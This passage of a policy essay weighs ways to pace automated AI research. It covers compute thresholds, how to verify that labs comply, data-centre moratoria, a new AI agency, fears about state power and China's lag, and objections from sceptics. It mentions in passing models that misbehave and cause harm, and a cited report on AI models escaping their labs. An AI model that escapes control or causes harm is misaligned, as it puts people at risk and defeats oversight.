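Fist and colleagues propose conditional pacing, in which the government would identify the kinds of automated research that are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a lab crossed one, the government would encourage it to move researchers and chips to serving customers and building new applications, or to making AI and society safer. Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

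Their example thresholds include a given rate of improvement between successive models, AI that finds an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system, and a set of incidents in which misbehaving models cause more than some amount of harm. The last would be the easiest to confirm, but only after the harm had happened.

It would be hard to tell whether a lab had moved its resources, because the same chips can run a safety experiment or train a stronger model, and some discoveries help with both. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible in principle to verify that a lab uses reinforcement learning only to make models safer. Simpler limits are easier to check. Inspectors could measure a data centre's power use, which differs between training a model and running one, or repeat a random sample of its computations. If a lab split a forbidden training run into 300 pieces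 and inspectors repeated 1% of the work, they would have a 95% chance of catching at least one piece.

That calculation assumes that inspectors know about every data centre and that the lab can't disguise the work. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on such verification. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that verification matters because companies and countries will slow down together only if they can check that the others are doing so. Research on verification is cheap compared with the harm a failed agreement would do, so it is worth funding even for people who doubt they would ever want to use it.

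### A ban on new data centres

A moratorium on new data centres is a much blunter proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have announced a federal bill, New York has paused permits for the largest new sites, and 14 states were considering moratoria by August. On 18 July, Americans in 42 states protested against data centres.

One advantage of this proposal is that the government could enforce a ban without sophisticated technology or help from the labs, because anyone can see a data centre going up. But existing data centres would keep running, and the labs could give research a larger share of their computing power. According to Fist and colleagues, leading AI companies already use more computing power to develop new models than to serve the public. Customers, including the security teams that use AI to find flaws, could therefore be the first to notice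 a shortage. Research could also move abroad.

Powell and Jung warn that pressure for blunt measures, from data-centre moratoria to outright bans on using AI, will grow if governments don't set clear direction or guardrails for AI. This is a good argument for preparing a narrower option. But some opponents of data centres care mainly about electricity prices or water, and a better plan for pacing AI research would not address those concerns.

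### Should there be a new agency?

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that Congress should stop patching old laws. They compare the patches to quick software fixes that make each later change harder. They want a new expert agency to enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect data. It would oversee more than the frontier labs, because AI companies also depend on cloud computing, search engines and app stores that Congress never properly regulated.

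Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an alternative: an industry-funded body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The heads of OpenAI and Microsoft praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart are sceptical of the proposal because FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed and is supervised by a government agency, whereas an AI version would have no such laws or supervision.

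The economist Yerbol Orynbayev, a former deputy prime minister of Kazakhstan, would go further. In *We need a Department of AI*, Orynbayev (2026) argues that the AI "czar" the administration has floated would have too few staff to audit companies and draft rules quickly. He also fears that another serious incident could frighten investors enough to damage the American economy.

The strongest reply is that a new department takes time to set up and run well. The Department of Homeland Security opened in March 2003, nine months after President George W. Bush proposed it, which was unusually fast. It combined 22 agencies, and ten years later GAO still listed its management as high-risk. A Department of AI would also have to hire from the same small pool of experts as CAISI. But Ramzanali and Lenhart are right that export controls are a poor basis for long-term policy. Congress could pursue both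 plans at once by enlarging CAISI now and providing in law for its staff to move to a new agency later.

### Fears about power, and about China

Some opponents of pacing fear international tyranny. Mowshowitz notes this fear with little sympathy, but it deserves a better answer. A government that can stop AI research can favour its friends or keep the best models for itself, and checking how everyone uses large computers would require a lot of surveillance. Narrow powers, court review and votes on renewal would reduce these risks but not remove them. But a government without defined powers may improvise, as in June.

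The objection about China is easier to quantify. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese models are about eight months behind American ones. If the United States halved its pace for six months while China kept its own, the lead would shrink to about five months. If American progress stopped for six months, the lead would shrink to about two. The United States could therefore slow down partially for a short time without an agreement and still keep its lead, but it could not do so for long. Theft could erase the lead much faster, because the labs cannot yet reliably protect their models from the best state hackers.

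The size of the lead also limits what restrictions can achieve. Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organisations to have models as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, and if the developers release them openly, nobody can recall them. Better computer security and disease monitoring would help no matter which country builds the next dangerous model, and neither requires trusting China.

### What if the acceleration is overstated?

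Sceptics expect bottlenecks to keep AI progress near its present trend, even if AI does all of the research. If they are right, a government that prepares for explosive progress will spend money and attention it needs elsewhere.

Most of the measures here, including trained reserves, working benefit systems and better security, would still be useful in that outcome. A trigger that is never reached requires little beyond the measurements. Fist and colleagues suggest that concrete thresholds could help the two camps compromise, since much of their disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. Sceptics who don't expect a speed-up can safely agree to strict rules that would apply only if one happened.

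Sceptics also worry that a temporary programme may become permanent, because officials whose jobs depend on a threat will seldom announce that it has passed. Preparation budgets should therefore have end dates too, and the people who decide whether to renew them should not work for the programme.
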